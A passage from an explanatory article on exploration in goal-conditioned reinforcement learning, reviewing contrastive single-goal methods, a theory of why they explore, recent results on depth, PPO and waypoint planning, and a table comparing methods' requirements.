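where the sum runs over the real future state and the others. The score comes to measure how much an action raises the chance of reaching a given state. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores for its goal. As in hindsight relabelling, failed episodes supply useful examples.

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) had the agent aim for one difficult goal in every episode. The obvious approach is to let it practise on easy goals first, and they had expected theirs to work badly. They tested it on a spiral maze and three robot tasks, such as putting a lid on a box. A random policy never succeeded in 400,000 episodes of the maze or 600,000 episodes of each robot task, so by the 3/N rule it would need more than 130,000 episodes on average for one success. Their agents first succeeded after 3,197 to 15,895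 episodes, depending on the task.

Before that first success, the robots had learned to move their arms, then to push the object, and then to pick it up. Aiming for the single goal also worked better than practising on goals of graded difficulty. Soft Actor-Critic rarely reached the goal on any of the tasks, whether its reward was sparse, sparse with hindsight relabelling, or dense.

### Why an unreached goal can guide the agent

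Liu and colleagues could not explain why the agent explored so well towards a goal it had never seen. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They prove, under some assumptions about how training turns out, that the policy behaves as if it earned a reward for visiting states whose representation ψ is similar to the goal's.

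An untrained network gives nearly the same representation to every state, so every state looks like the goal. Training on failed episodes then makes the visited states look less like the goal, because a feature they all share doesn't help distinguish one from another. Unvisited states still look like the goal, so the agent heads for them. Once the agent reaches the real goal, the states along its route become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to repeat that route. This resembles using optimistic initial values, since every unfamiliar state looks good until the agent has tried it.

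The researchers tested this by editing the representations. When they gave a patch of a maze the same representation as the goal, the agent often made a detour through the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave one room the opposite representation, the agent avoided that room and found another way. A small version without neural networks, which stored one list of numbers per state, explored the same way. A version that stored only a separate similarity score for each pair of states needed about 100 times as much experience. The shared structure of the lists therefore matters more than the neural network.

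When Liu and colleagues set an unreachable goal, the agent moved towards it, got stuck and left much of the maze unexplored. The theory covers only tasks that consist of reaching a state, not rewards that balance several aims, such as the one in continuous MountainCar.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, increased the depth of contrastive learners from the usual four layers to 64, and in some tests to 1,024. Agents with deeper networks spent two to five times as long near the goal in robot-arm tasks and over 50 times as long in some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The humanoid fell or threw itself at the target with four layers but walked there upright with 16. These agents practised on a range of goals, so the results don't show what depth does for an agent with only one goal.

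Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, combined the contrastive score with PPO. Their agents always aimed for a single goal and received no reward, yet they matched or beat PPO with hand-written dense rewards on 12 of 18 tasks. The advantage was clearest in Connector, a puzzle in which several agents have to link points on a grid without blocking each other:

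| Grid | Agents | Contrastive, no reward | PPO, dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 by 5 | 3 | About 91% | About 91% |
| 10 by 10 | 10 | 46.2% | 39.3% |
| 15 by 15 | 23 | 10.7% | 0.6% |

The method did worse than dense rewards in tasks with continuous actions. On each of two tasks, the researchers also tried seven reasonable reward functions and seven goal descriptions. Results varied far more with the reward than with the goal description, so a rough goal description may be a safer starting point than a rough reward.

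Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compared agents that aimed only for the final goal during training with agents that aimed for places they had already visited and that seemed to lead towards the goal. Aiming only for the final goal gave higher success rates on three tasks in which a robot arm pushes a cylinder. But on two tasks where the agent rarely reached the goal early in training, most runs that aimed only for the final goal failed. Every run with intermediate targets reached the goal at least occasionally, on all nine tasks, though success rates were often still low. The best method succeeded 8.4 per cent of the time in a maze with a humanoid and 18.4 per cent in the hardest maze with a four-legged robot.

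The most impressive results so far come from Park, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals. Exploration bonuses, including random network distillation, produced no successes on the eight-cube task in a billion steps.

The agent places the representations of its current state and its goal on a sphere and calculates a series of waypoints between them. It sets the number of waypoints based on the estimated distance to the goal, then heads for the furthest one it predicts it can reach. It repeats this calculation at regular intervals, using fewer waypoints as the tower grows. When the researchers kept the number of waypoints constant, the agent made little progress on the eight-cube tower.

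For the tallest tower, the agent moved the cubes directly with simulated forces. With a robot gripper, it stacked up to five cubes, which none of the five rival methods ever managed. Park and colleagues also tested mazes with one fixed goal at the furthest point. Their agent had the highest success rate there, and three of the five rivals never succeeded. All the tests were in simulation, where the agents received exact positions and speeds instead of camera images, and they needed a great deal of practice.

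### What each method requires

A designer's choice of remedy depends mainly on what is available. Resets to chosen states are usually possible in a simulator but not on a physical robot. Describing the goal is easy for MountainCar, where it is any state with x of at least 0.5, but hard for a task such as driving well.

| Method | Resets to chosen states | Goal description | Demonstrations | Useful notion of novelty |
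|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit-count bonus | No | No | No | Yes, to decide which states count as the same |
| Random network distillation | No | No | No | Yes, prediction error has to reflect it |
| Persistent actions | No | No | No | No, but the timing has to suit the task |
| Heavy-tailed policy | No | No | No | No, but extreme actions have to be useful |
| Go-Explore | Yes, or a policy that can return to them | No | No, it makes its own | Yes, to group similar states |
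| Hindsight experience replay | No | Yes, with a check for any goal | No | No |
| Starts near the goal | Yes | Yes, as states near the goal | No | No |
| Imitation before training | No | No | Yes | No |
| Contrastive learning with one goal | No | Yes, as an example of the goal state | No | No, it develops during training |
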